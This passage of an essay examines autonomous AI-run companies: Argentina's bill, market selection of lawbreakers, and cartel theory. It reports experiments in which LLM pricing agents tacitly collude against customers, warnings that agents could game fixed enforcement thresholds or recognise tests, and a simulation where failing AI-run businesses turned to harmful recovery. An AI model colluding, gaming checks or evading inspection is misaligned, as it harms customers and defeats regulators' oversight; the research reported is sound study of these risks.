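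Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies registry in Buenos Aires, offered senators a different reassurance about DAOs. Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) quotes him saying that software has no morals, so if someone programs it to obey the law it always will. His claim is not true of today's AI agents, and the Buenos Aires researchers say nobody can guarantee that current systems will follow a given rule in every situation. It may be nearly true of a simple program that releases a payment on a fixed date.

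### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. PYMNTS reports his warning that legal status would give AI agents an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems. According to The Next Web, he also argued that removing the accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law is meant to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, an early success for limited liability. Harari recalled that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

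Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if companies run by AI are riskier, it matters even more to know which assets a victim can claim. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection. He added that human managers also look for loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing the corporation after the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. The penalties for human-run companies would apply to autonomous ones too, and the state could seize their assets or dissolve them. He blamed the state for the Dutch East India Company's conduct because it had given the company the power to govern territory, make treaties and use military force.

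The point about net worth is good if the alternative is software that belongs to nobody, but often the alternative is a person or firm that owes the full amount. Milei's own article cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which an American federal court found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would leave its members without limited liability. Compared with that ruling, the Argentine bill would protect investors more and victims less. That protection might lead investors to start more useful companies, which is the usual argument for limited liability, but victims would bear part of the losses.

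Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself. Harari complained that an AI cannot go to prison, but he also said that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. Milei concluded that an AI would have more at stake than a human executive and would probably stay strictly within the law.

That may be right for a company in good health. But a company might face bankruptcy tomorrow unless it finds $10 million, which it can do only by dumping its waste. If dumping gave it an 80 per cent chance of surviving, an agent that feared bankruptcy like death would dump. The same fear can therefore make a rich company cautious and a failing one reckless, so Harari's two claims are compatible. There is some evidence for this in the *Claude Coke* simulation, where losses pushed failing businesses towards harmful ways of recovering.

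Harari feared powerful AI corporations, but Milei expected AI to make businesses easier to start and companies smaller as a result. None of these companies could then hold the kind of power that Milei fears in governments. If he is right, however, more companies will be judgment-proof, since small companies usually have fewer assets to seize.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate's committee on general legislation began its hearings in June. Some opposition to the bill came from people with concerns other than AI. La Nación's *Senado* reports that Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies registry, told the committee in August that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all responsibility. Argentina's main association of manufacturers asked the government to withdraw both new forms of company.

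On 20 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need people who bear responsibility. According to El Cronista, the government's allies had insisted on this, and Sturzenegger agreed and helped draft the new wording. This would change the bill's central idea, but how much it helped victims would depend on who the responsible person was. If the company chose someone with $200,000, a court could collect $15.2 million instead of $15 million, which would barely change the calculation. The threat of prison might still make that person act, but only if they could stop the agent.

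In September, more than thirty civil-society groups wrote to Bullrich asking for a public hearing and the removal of both kinds of company from the bill. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that they also wanted a human to document any significant act a company takes through AI and authorise it in advance. A company that followed this rule would no longer be autonomous. The groups asked that any future law on companies run by AI require audits and insurance.

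In early October the bill was still before the Senate. Milei has since called Congress into an extraordinary session for December 2026, but the companies bill is not among the eleven agenda items listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026). Congress may consider only the listed items in such a session, as El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains, so the bill cannot become law before 2027 unless the government adds it to the agenda.

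## Do competition and takeovers remove companies that break the law?

A court can punish a company that breaks the law only if the company is caught and has assets to seize. But a company that cheats may also lose customers, suppliers and lenders, even if it is never taken to court. On an optimistic view, these losses shrink the company until a better-run rival buys it. A more pessimistic view is that markets favour whatever earns the most, including breaking the law when companies can get away with it.

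### How a market might remove cheats

Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at 5 per cent interest and makes an extra $3 million a year by cheating its suppliers. If its lenders hear about this and begin to doubt its accounts, they might demand 9 per cent. The company would then pay an extra $4 million a year in interest, $1 million more than it gains by cheating. Honest rivals would have more to invest and would gradually take its customers.

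This could happen even if no company understood why honesty was profitable. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew it was the right one. In the same way, only companies that make profits survive, whatever their motives. Other companies then copy the survivors, which Alchian compared to heredity in biology.

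A company's survival is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because lawbreakers can survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, purely by luck. Similarly, if the authorities catch 5 per cent of the remaining law-breaking companies each year, nearly 130 out of 1,000 will still have clean records after 40 years.

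In 1965 the American law professor Henry Manne described how takeovers discipline managers. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under good managers, but its shares sell for a total of $70 million because its current managers are bad. An outsider can buy it for $85 million and replace the managers. The outsider and the old shareholders each gain $15 million.

Not every takeover fits this description. In a thesis on hostile takeovers, Bhide (1988) quotes a former company chairman who thought most recent major targets had been successful and at least reasonably well managed. Executives are not neutral about takeovers, but buyers have other motives, such as saving tax or combining two similar businesses.

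Both arguments also assume that breaking the law makes a company less valuable. That is likely if the victims are its trading partners and they notice. But if a company dumps waste in a river, the victims are people downstream who may never have bought anything from it. Its customers may even benefit, because it can charge them less.

### When outlaws grow faster

Market selection is the growth of companies with higher returns at the expense of the rest, whatever the source of the returns. Suppose outlaws hold 1 per cent of an economy's capital and law-abiding companies hold the other 99 per cent. The law-abiding companies stay the same size, while the outlaws earn an extra 5 per cent each period from crime and reinvest it. After t periods, the ratio of outlaw capital to law-abiding capital is

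(1/99) × 1.05^t.

The outlaws hold half of all capital when this ratio reaches 1, after about 94 periods. That would take about 94 years if a period is a year, but less than two years if companies reinvested their profits every week. The outlaws would be easy to overlook for much of that time, since after 47 periods they would still hold only about 9 per cent of the capital.

A large enough expected penalty reverses the result. Suppose that in each period the authorities catch one outlaw in ten and take 70 per cent of its original capital. Fines then cost the outlaws as a group 7 per cent of their capital per period, which is more than the 5 per cent they gain, so their capital shrinks by 2 per cent. A fine of 50 per cent would only cancel the gain. This is the same condition as for deterrence, but it holds even if the agents don't fear the penalty, because an outlaw that pays a fine has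 less capital to invest.

The authorities cannot take more than a company has. An outlaw that starts the period with $100 million has $105 million after its crimes. If the chance of punishment is below 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent, outlaws grow as a group even if the courts take everything from those they punish.

Penalties also work much better if they start early. If the authorities waited until outlaws held half of all capital and then made them shrink by 2 per cent a period, the outlaws' share would take about 227 periods to fall back to 1 per cent.

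### Honest owners under pressure

In this example, each company always obeyed the law or always broke it. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) explains how competition can also corrupt owners who would prefer to behave well. He treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of when they are richer. When one company cuts costs through misconduct, it can lower its prices. Its rivals then earn less, so their owners become less willing to pay for good conduct.

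One of Shleifer's examples is a bribe that reduces a tax or tariff. Suppose a machine part costs $90 to import, plus a $10 tariff, and sells for $100. A company that pays a customs officer $4 to overlook the tariff has costs of $94. It can cut its price to $95 and still make $1 on each part, but a company that pays the tariff loses $5 on every sale at that price. Neither the company paying the bribe nor the officer has any reason to report it. This kind of offence would be especially tempting in Moravec's scheme, because he expected tax to be a company's biggest expense.

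Shleifer was not convinced by economists who expect markets to correct misconduct eventually, for example because the public turns against products made by children and pays more for alternatives. He argued that most customers want cheaper shoes now, and that a small supplier that refuses to hire children may go out of business before public opinion can help it. He thought moral pressure could work on a company like Nike, which makes good profits from its name, but rarely on companies that are barely breaking even. He also doubted that governments with weak enforcement could overcome competitive pressure to cut costs.

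Even so, Shleifer was optimistic about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement.

An AI agent running a company will not become less honest as profits fall if it has internalised the law and its scoring weights are fixed. It will keep paying the tariff until the company runs out of money. Competition would then bankrupt honest companies instead of corrupting them. The agent would also not become more ethical as its company grew richer, so Shleifer's long-run optimism would hold only if people spent some of their growing wealth on enforcement or on buying from honest companies.

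*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) disputes the general claim that competition erodes morality. In its model, intense competition does not crowd out consequentialist ethics, which judges an action by its results. But Dewatripont and Tirole found that such competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations, which might therefore need protection. A company that refused to break the law even when nobody could catch it might well count as a highly ethical supplier.

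### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measured some of this pressure using 28 million car emissions tests that 11,423 facilities in New York State, mostly private garages, carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed. A driver's repairs and servicing could be worth more than $2,000 a year to a garage, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year.

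Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, an extra rival led to a pass for about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Other patterns in the data suggest that cheating, rather than better repairs, raised pass rates. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, so they had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were other garages nearby. Competition also had a clear effect on pass rates for cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but almost no effect for newer cars.

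Garages in their first year responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. Their survival was also at risk, since 40 per cent of new garages stopped testing within a year.

In 2010 the state revoked 66 garage licences and suspended 109, which together affected fewer than 2 per cent of the facilities in the study. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed, so most garages that cheated probably kept their licences.

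The study shows that customers will not always punish lawbreaking. Drivers wanted a pass, and the extra pollution mostly harmed other people. The results do not show that competition always increases crime. Each rival had only a small effect, and because the price was fixed, companies could not compete by cutting prices, the most obvious lawful way to do so.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on carmakers that also linked stronger competition to more cheating. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was in a laboratory test and changed how it ran. Inspectors face the same difficulty with AI agents that can recognise a test.

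### When buyers cannot see what they are buying

In the cases so far, outlaws had an advantage because crime earned them extra profit. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which a faulty machine can spread without earning its owner anything extra. Hadfield and Koh's survey reported the result, which is that human consumption falls to zero. The reason is what buyers can observe about a machine before they pay for it.

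In the model, each firm owns one machine and buys electricity for it. The machine's software contains a number, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to make new machines, then uses whatever is left to make goods for people. It installs a copy of its software on every machine it makes. People cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine receives.

Suppose a machine on normal power produces 3 units, counting both new machines and goods, before it wears out. An efficient machine has h = 1, so it makes one replacement and 2 units of goods. A copying error then creates a mutant with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 new machines and 1.9 units of goods on average. If a new machine sells for the same price as a unit of goods, the mutant's owner earns as much as everyone else and has no reason to get rid of it, but the number of mutants grows by 10 per cent every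 round.

**If buyers can read the software**, the market can set a separate price for mutants. Suppose that price is zero. The owner of an efficient machine pays 1 for it, sells its replacement for 1, and spends the 2 units it earns from goods on electricity, so it breaks even. The owner of a mutant that uses the same amount of electricity earns only 1.9 from goods and gets nothing for the new machines, so it loses 0.1 and would do better to cut the power. Ely and Szentes prove that at these prices no owner will give a mutant enough electricity to make more than one copy of itself, so the mutants cannot spread.

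**If buyers can see nothing**, all machines sell for the same price and receive the same amount of electricity, so any mutant with h above 1 spreads. Because the supply of electricity is fixed, each machine gets less as the number of machines grows. Eventually, each has just enough to make one new machine and no goods. This is the only stable outcome, because no mutant can make more copies than that.

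**Buyers can see an imperfect signal.** Ely and Szentes think this case is the most realistic. Buyers observe how many machines a seller's machine has produced, plus a random error of up to a in either direction. Efficient machines produce exactly one, so any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a looks normal. Suppose buyers scrap all the new machines whenever the reading is above 1 + a. A mutant's descendants then multiply in each round by

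h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. As h rises slightly above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of an abnormal reading rises much more slowly, because the model assumes that errors near the limit are very rare. Some mutants therefore always spread, however accurate the signal. Once again, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines.

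The theorem does not establish how fast this would happen. Suppose errors range from −0.1 to 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards both ends. A mutant that makes 1.05 copies has a 12.5 per cent chance of an abnormal reading, so its descendants decline by about 8 per cent a round. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies has a 0.5 per cent chance, so its descendants increase by about 0.5 per cent a round and would need about 930 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of machines to half. If the signal were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading mutants would need about 92,000 rounds. Better inspection could therefore keep Ely and Szentes's efficient economy going for a very long time, although it cannot make that economy stable.

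The result also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant that makes 1.01 copies would have a 5 per cent chance of an abnormal reading, and its descendants would decline by about 4 per cent a round. The model has no regulator to inspect machines or order repairs.

Ely and Szentes's mutants waste resources but break no laws. An agent that gains a little from minor offences is similarly hard to detect, though, because its results look like normal variation. Inspectors and buyers may catch companies that commit large frauds but miss those that underpay their taxes by 1 per cent.

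*The Selfish Machine* argues, more hopefully, that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems, because people with foresight can choose systems for traits such as docility and obedience. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), this was largely a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. But *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. An economy of autonomous companies comes close to that case, because companies would choose and copy the agents, while people would mostly choose between products.

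### What a takeover does to a software agent

The new owner of a human company can dismiss its managers, but it also inherits thousands of employees and their habits. An autonomous company's policy, meaning the AI agent and the instructions that make its decisions, is a set of files. A buyer could replace the policy with its own, keep it running in the business it has bought, or copy it across all its operations, and any of these might take an afternoon.

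Suppose a law-abiding company with 20 per cent of the economy's capital buys the only outlaw, which has 1 per cent. If the buyer replaces the outlaw's policy with its own, no outlaws remain. If it keeps the outlaw's policy only in the acquired business, that policy still controls 1 per cent of capital. If it adopts the outlaw's policy throughout the company, that policy controls 21 per cent. Reaching that share through growth alone would have taken about 67 periods at the rate in the earlier example.

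A law-abiding company might copy a lawbreaker's policy by mistake, because it can see the lawbreaker's profits more easily than their cause. Alchian expected companies to copy whatever successful companies had in common. The economist Sidney Winter objected that other companies cannot learn a behaviour that succeeded without anyone intending it. That objection is much weaker for software, because a buyer can copy an entire agent, including whatever makes it break the law, without understanding it.

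A careful buyer could test the agent before making an offer, as an insurer might, but it could still miss small offences.

Even a buyer that finds the offences may want to continue them. Suppose an outlaw makes $10 million a year lawfully and another $5 million from crime, and buyers will pay ten times a company's yearly profit. A buyer that plans to obey the law will offer up to $100 million, but one that plans to continue the crimes will offer up to $150 million, so another outlaw buys the company. If the expected penalties are $7 million a year, however, the company is worth only $80 million to a buyer that continues the crimes, so the law-abiding buyer outbids it and replaces the policy.

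These penalties must also fall on the buyer. In a merger, the combined company generally takes on the outlaw's debts, including unpaid fines. But a company that buys only the agent and the equipment can usually leave the fines with the old company, which may have nothing left to pay them. It could also license a copy of the agent without buying any of the business. If a court dissolves the outlaw, the liquidator might sell the agent to the highest bidder, and several other companies could end up running the outlaw's policy unless the law requires someone to delete or repair the agent first.

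Companies that break the law can also take over companies that obey it. Shleifer described a takeover market in which companies must acquire others or be acquired themselves, and a high share price makes acquiring easier. This rewards companies that exaggerate their earnings. Suppose two companies each have 100 million shares and a true value of $100 million, but one has inflated its earnings and its shares trade at $1.50. It can issue 80 million new shares, worth $120 million at that price, and use them to buy its honest rival. The combined company is really worth $200 million, and the honest company's owners hold 80 million of its 180 million shares, worth about $89 million, so they have lost about $11 million. The dishonest company can now run both businesses under its own policy.

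A hostile bidder could not take over some companies that break the law. A memberless company of the kind Bayern described has no owners to sell their interests to a bidder, so a buyer could get its assets only if the company agreed to sell them or a court forced it to.

Takeovers remove lawbreaking only if penalties already make it unprofitable and buyers can recognise it. A buyer can then change a lawbreaking company's policy in a day, without waiting for the company to go bankrupt. If lawbreaking is profitable, or if buyers mistake its profits for the results of skill, takeovers spread it faster than growth alone would. Even when a law-abiding buyer replaces a lawbreaking company's policy, the market has one fewer independent seller, which can make it easier for the remaining companies to fix prices.

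## Would breaking up large companies stop them colluding?

Takeovers reduce the number of independent companies, and Moravec's breakup clause would increase it again. The clause is meant to prevent any company from being able to defy all the others, and to make companies that sell the same thing compete. A breakup can achieve the first without the second. If a giant splits into a hundred small companies that all keep charging the giant's prices, none of them can defy the rest, but customers are no better off. Moravec also wanted antitrust provisions to limit collusion, but he did not say how they would work.

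### Dividing a company that is already too strong

Suppose a rule required a company to divide once it held 20 per cent of the economy's capital. If a company with 21 per cent refuses, the others still hold 79 per cent and can probably make it comply by refusing to trade with it. If it has already reached 60 per cent, a boycott may hurt the other companies more than it hurts the one they are boycotting.

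The limit therefore has to be low enough to leave time to act. In the earlier example, outlaws grew 5 per cent faster than other companies in each period. At that rate, a company would take about 28 periods to grow from 20 per cent of all capital to half, but only about 8 to grow from 40 per cent. A merger could leave the others no time to act, since three companies with 19 per cent each would immediately hold 57 per cent, so the rule would also have to forbid mergers that cross the limit.

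Moravec's clause makes a company want to divide once it reaches 20 per cent, so nobody has to overpower it, however large it is. A company that has reached 60 per cent has therefore almost certainly lost the clause or found a way round it. The clause reduces the number of companies that the others have to confront, but it does not help them against the most dangerous one.

A company could get round the clause by owning very little but supplying the AI agent that runs hundreds of other companies. It could then change what they all did with a single update. To prevent this, the clause would have to count control over other companies' agents as well as property.

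### How large can a cartel be?

Economists have a standard formula for whether a price cartel can last. Suppose n companies with equal costs sell the same product and together earn a profit of M per round at the cartel price, or M/n each. A company that charges one cent less takes every customer for one round and earns almost M. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything again. A profit of M/n in every round is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) today, so each company does best to keep to the cartel if

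M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. Splitting each member of a two-company cartel in half therefore makes the cartel harder to sustain.

How much harder collusion becomes depends on how often the companies can change their prices. If they change them once a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, δ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and a cartel of up to 21 companies can last. If they change them every day, δ is about 0.99987 and the limit rises to about 7,500. At this interest rate, a permanent daily income is worth about 7,500 days' income. A member of a cartel of n companies can earn n times its usual daily profit by cheating for one day, but then loses its income for good, so cheating pays only if n is above about 7,500.

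In this model, a regulator could not stop collusion by breaking four companies into 400. If companies changed their prices hourly, even 100,000 of them could keep a cartel going.

### What the formula leaves out

A real cartel of 7,500 companies is unrealistic because the formula leaves out most of what makes cartels fail. For example, it assumes that everyone sees a price cut within a day. That may be true of prices on a website, but a company could give one large customer a secret discount. If the others took a month to find out, the cheat would earn M for 30 days instead of one, and the limit would fall to about 250 companies. If they took a year, it would fall to 21. AI agents might be better than people at hiding discounts or better at detecting them, and we can't tell which from the formula.

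High prices also attract new companies. Suppose a cartel earns 100 a day in total, before each company's fixed costs of 5 a day. New companies will keep joining until there are 20 of them and none makes a profit. Customers still pay the cartel price, because the extra profit has gone into running 20 companies where a few would do. Customers benefit only if some of the new companies refuse to join the cartel.

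Unequal costs can break a cartel no matter how patient its members are. In the earlier vending-machine example, three companies with costs of $1.50 a bottle shared 30 customers a day equally at a price of $2.15. If one of them could buy bottles for $1.10, it would earn $10.50 a day in the cartel. By charging $1.49, which the others could not match without losing money, it would take all 30 customers and earn $11.70 a day indefinitely. The others could keep it in the cartel by giving it 12 of the 30 customers, but someone would have to propose that split and the rest would have to accept it.

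The companies must also settle on one of the many prices that satisfy the formula, and a large group is less likely to do that without communicating.

### Mavericks

Competition lawyers call a company that keeps undercutting the others a maverick. The company with the $1.10 bottles is one, and customers pay $1.49 instead of $2.15 because of it.

One of the maverick's rivals could buy it, leaving two sellers with 15 customers a day each. If the buyer used the cheaper supplier for all its bottles, it would earn $15.75 a day at the cartel price but only $11.70 by undercutting, so it would prefer to keep the price high. It could also outbid any buyer that planned to continue the price cuts, since the maverick is worth only $11.70 a day to that buyer. A breakup clause based on a company's share of the whole economy would not apply, because the market for bottled drinks in one building is far too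 small.

Partly for this reason, an American court in 2011 blocked H&R Block, a large tax-preparation company, from buying TaxACT. TaxACT was a smaller competitor whose free offers had pressured bigger companies to make their own.

A company can be a maverick without having lower costs than its rivals, simply because its agent refuses to collude, as GPT-5.5 did in the vending-machine tests. A company that bought the maverick could then end the price competition by replacing that agent with its own, perhaps without realising it.

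### What pricing agents do

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that made economists take this problem seriously. Two simple Q-learning programs, which try out prices and keep a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market with no way to communicate. They earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. With three programs the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent, so having more sellers helped customers but did not restore competition.

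These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in the same two-seller market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see recent prices and leave themselves short notes. They soon charged more than the competitive price, and their notes often included concerns about price wars. Small changes to the prompt's wording changed their prices.

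Later experiments varied the number of sellers, but their results differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long planning horizons charged 22 per cent above the competitive price, three charged 36 per cent above it, four 11 per cent and five 3 per cent. Larger groups took longer to settle on a price, and groups of five had not settled on one when the experiment ended. This suggests the agents had trouble coordinating, which the cartel formula leaves out, although five agents might have succeeded with more time.

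*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found strong collusion in some markets with four sellers. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and the sellers could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Four copies of a Claude model captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, four copies of a Gemini model 72 per cent, and four copies of a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. Four copies of a GPT model captured none, but customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge and drove buyers away.

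The products in Lee's market were not identical, so a company that cut its price could not take every customer. In that market, four companies need a δ of only about 0.56 to sustain a perfect cartel, instead of the 0.75 they would need if their products were identical. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

Learning programs have also colluded in simulated financial markets. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study by researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and leaves less profit for everyone. The programs learned to trade cautiously, and all of them earned more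 than they would have in a competitive market.

The programs colluded in two ways. In one model, they traded cautiously until there was a large price swing and then traded very aggressively, which works like the threat of a price war. In the other, a program that had lost money on a risky strategy never used it again, even when it would have been profitable on average. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity".

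The cartel formula does not apply to programs that have stopped competing. They do not compare the profit from a price cut with the cost of later punishment, so adding sellers does not make them more likely to cut prices. A ban on price-fixing agreements would not cover them either, because they never made one. Itay Goldstein, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that regulators should stop thinking of collusion as something that requires communication.

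### Two halves with the same model

When a court breaks up a company run by people, it has to decide which half gets each factory and each member of staff, but it can give both halves a copy of an AI agent. The quickest way to carry out the breakup clause would be to give each half a complete copy of the agent, its data and its records. The copies would probably behave alike, so each half could predict the other by working out what it would do itself. If both concluded that a price cut would start a price war, both would keep the old company's price without exchanging a message.

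Running copies of the same agent would also remove the main advantage of having many sellers. Suppose each of 20 companies has a 95 per cent chance of running an agent that is willing to hold a high price. If the agents are independent, all 20 will be willing only 36 per cent of the time, so customers can usually find at least one seller that will undercut the rest. If all 20 companies run the same agent, the chance that all are willing is 95 per cent.

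Copies of the same agent may come to behave differently as they deal with different customers and keep different notes. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which initially identical agents took on different roles. But agents with different roles can still collude. Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between two sellers lower prices.

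| Difference between the two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One runs a larger version of the model | 21% |
| One plans ahead and the other does not | 10% |
| One is a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One has less data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

A difference in model size barely reduced collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Differences in planning horizon and data reduced it much more. A short-sighted seller has more reason to cut its price now, and a seller that cannot see its competitor's prices cannot tell when to punish a cut.

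Models from different companies do not reliably compete either. Lee tested every pairing of the four models, with two sellers running each, and also markets where each of the four sellers ran a different model. On average, the mixed markets were no less collusive than those where every seller ran the same model. Only the markets with all four models were significantly better for customers than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others charged a few cents less. Gemini therefore earned the least of the three models that colluded. Once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so prices stayed high with little of the punishment that a textbook cartel depends on.

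Some evidence from real markets suggests that the number of companies using pricing software matters. Lee cites research on German petrol stations that found profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

A useful breakup order would therefore have to do more than create two companies. It could give each company only its own customers' records, stop them sharing price data, and set different planning horizons. It could also require one company to replace its agent with a different type. But the new agent might be worse, and the company might then lose customers and become a target for a takeover that would undo the breakup. Keppo and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should check whether it would give previously different companies the same pricing goals.

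### Rules with penalties

If breakups don't reliably stop collusion, regulators could punish the collusion itself. The vending-machine tests didn't compare the same market with and without penalties. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making that comparison.

In the simulated market, two companies made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Under one set of costs, for example, each company could make one of the products more cheaply than its competitor. The companies could collude without talking if each stopped making one product and left it to the other. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both against copies of themselves and against each other. They ran the market 90 times without rules, 90 times with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 times with an automatic enforcement system.

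The enforcement system was an ordinary program that checked for signs such as one company dominating a product. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a company from the market for several rounds.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The written ban had no reliable effect, and average collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini was higher with it. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six pairings. Mixing models did not reduce collusion by itself. Without rules, GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini colluded more than either did with a copy of itself.

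Enforcement relied on continued punishment rather than on deterring the agents permanently. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The results may also overstate how much customers would gain. The researchers measured collusion by how far each company specialised and how far one company dominated each product, and the enforcement system used the same two measures. An agent could learn to keep both low while still holding back production to raise prices. The companies' total profit fell by 16 per cent, but the fines may account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two companies is very simple.

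Even so, the system had advantages that competition authorities lack. It had data on every company's output in every round and could impose a fine almost immediately.

### How long breakups take

Courts are much slower. The table shows two American breakups and two recent cases in which judges refused to order one.

| Company | Government sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Supreme Court ordered a breakup into 34 companies in 1911 |
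| AT&T | 1974 | Settled in 1982 and split into eight companies in 1984 |
| Google (search) | 2020 | Judge refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser in 2025 |
| Google (advertising technology) | 2023 | Judge refused to order the sale of an ad exchange in 2026 |

When Standard Oil was split up, each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, so the same people owned companies that were supposed to compete. Many of the companies at first kept to their old territories instead of competing, and two of the largest descendants, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. A breakup in which both halves keep the same AI agent is similar, since neither half has much reason to compete with the other.

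AT&T's breakup did more for competition, but mainly because it separated different kinds of business. AT&T kept the long-distance service, and seven regional companies took over local calls. Competitors such as MCI could then reach local customers on equal terms, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. The regional companies competed little with one another for local calls, because each served a different part of the country. By the end of 2006, one of them had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name. Moravec's clause would need to prevent divided companies from merging again.

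In Google's advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that the company had illegally monopolised two markets. Google had tied its ad exchange, where publishers auction advertising space, to the software publishers use to manage that space. The government wanted Google to sell the exchange. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to order this, writing that a sale might seem simple in theory but would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", as National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she also applied a legal test that requires a strong causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, and lawful advantages had helped Google too.

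Google must instead end the tie, give competitors access to its auctions and accept a monitor who can inspect its source code. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* says these rules will last six years, not the 15 the government requested. The Department of Justice (2026) still called the ruling substantial relief. Constantin's (2026) *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* reports that the European Commission had said only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct.

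American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. The Google cases are not over. *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. In the advertising case, the parties were still working out the final judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

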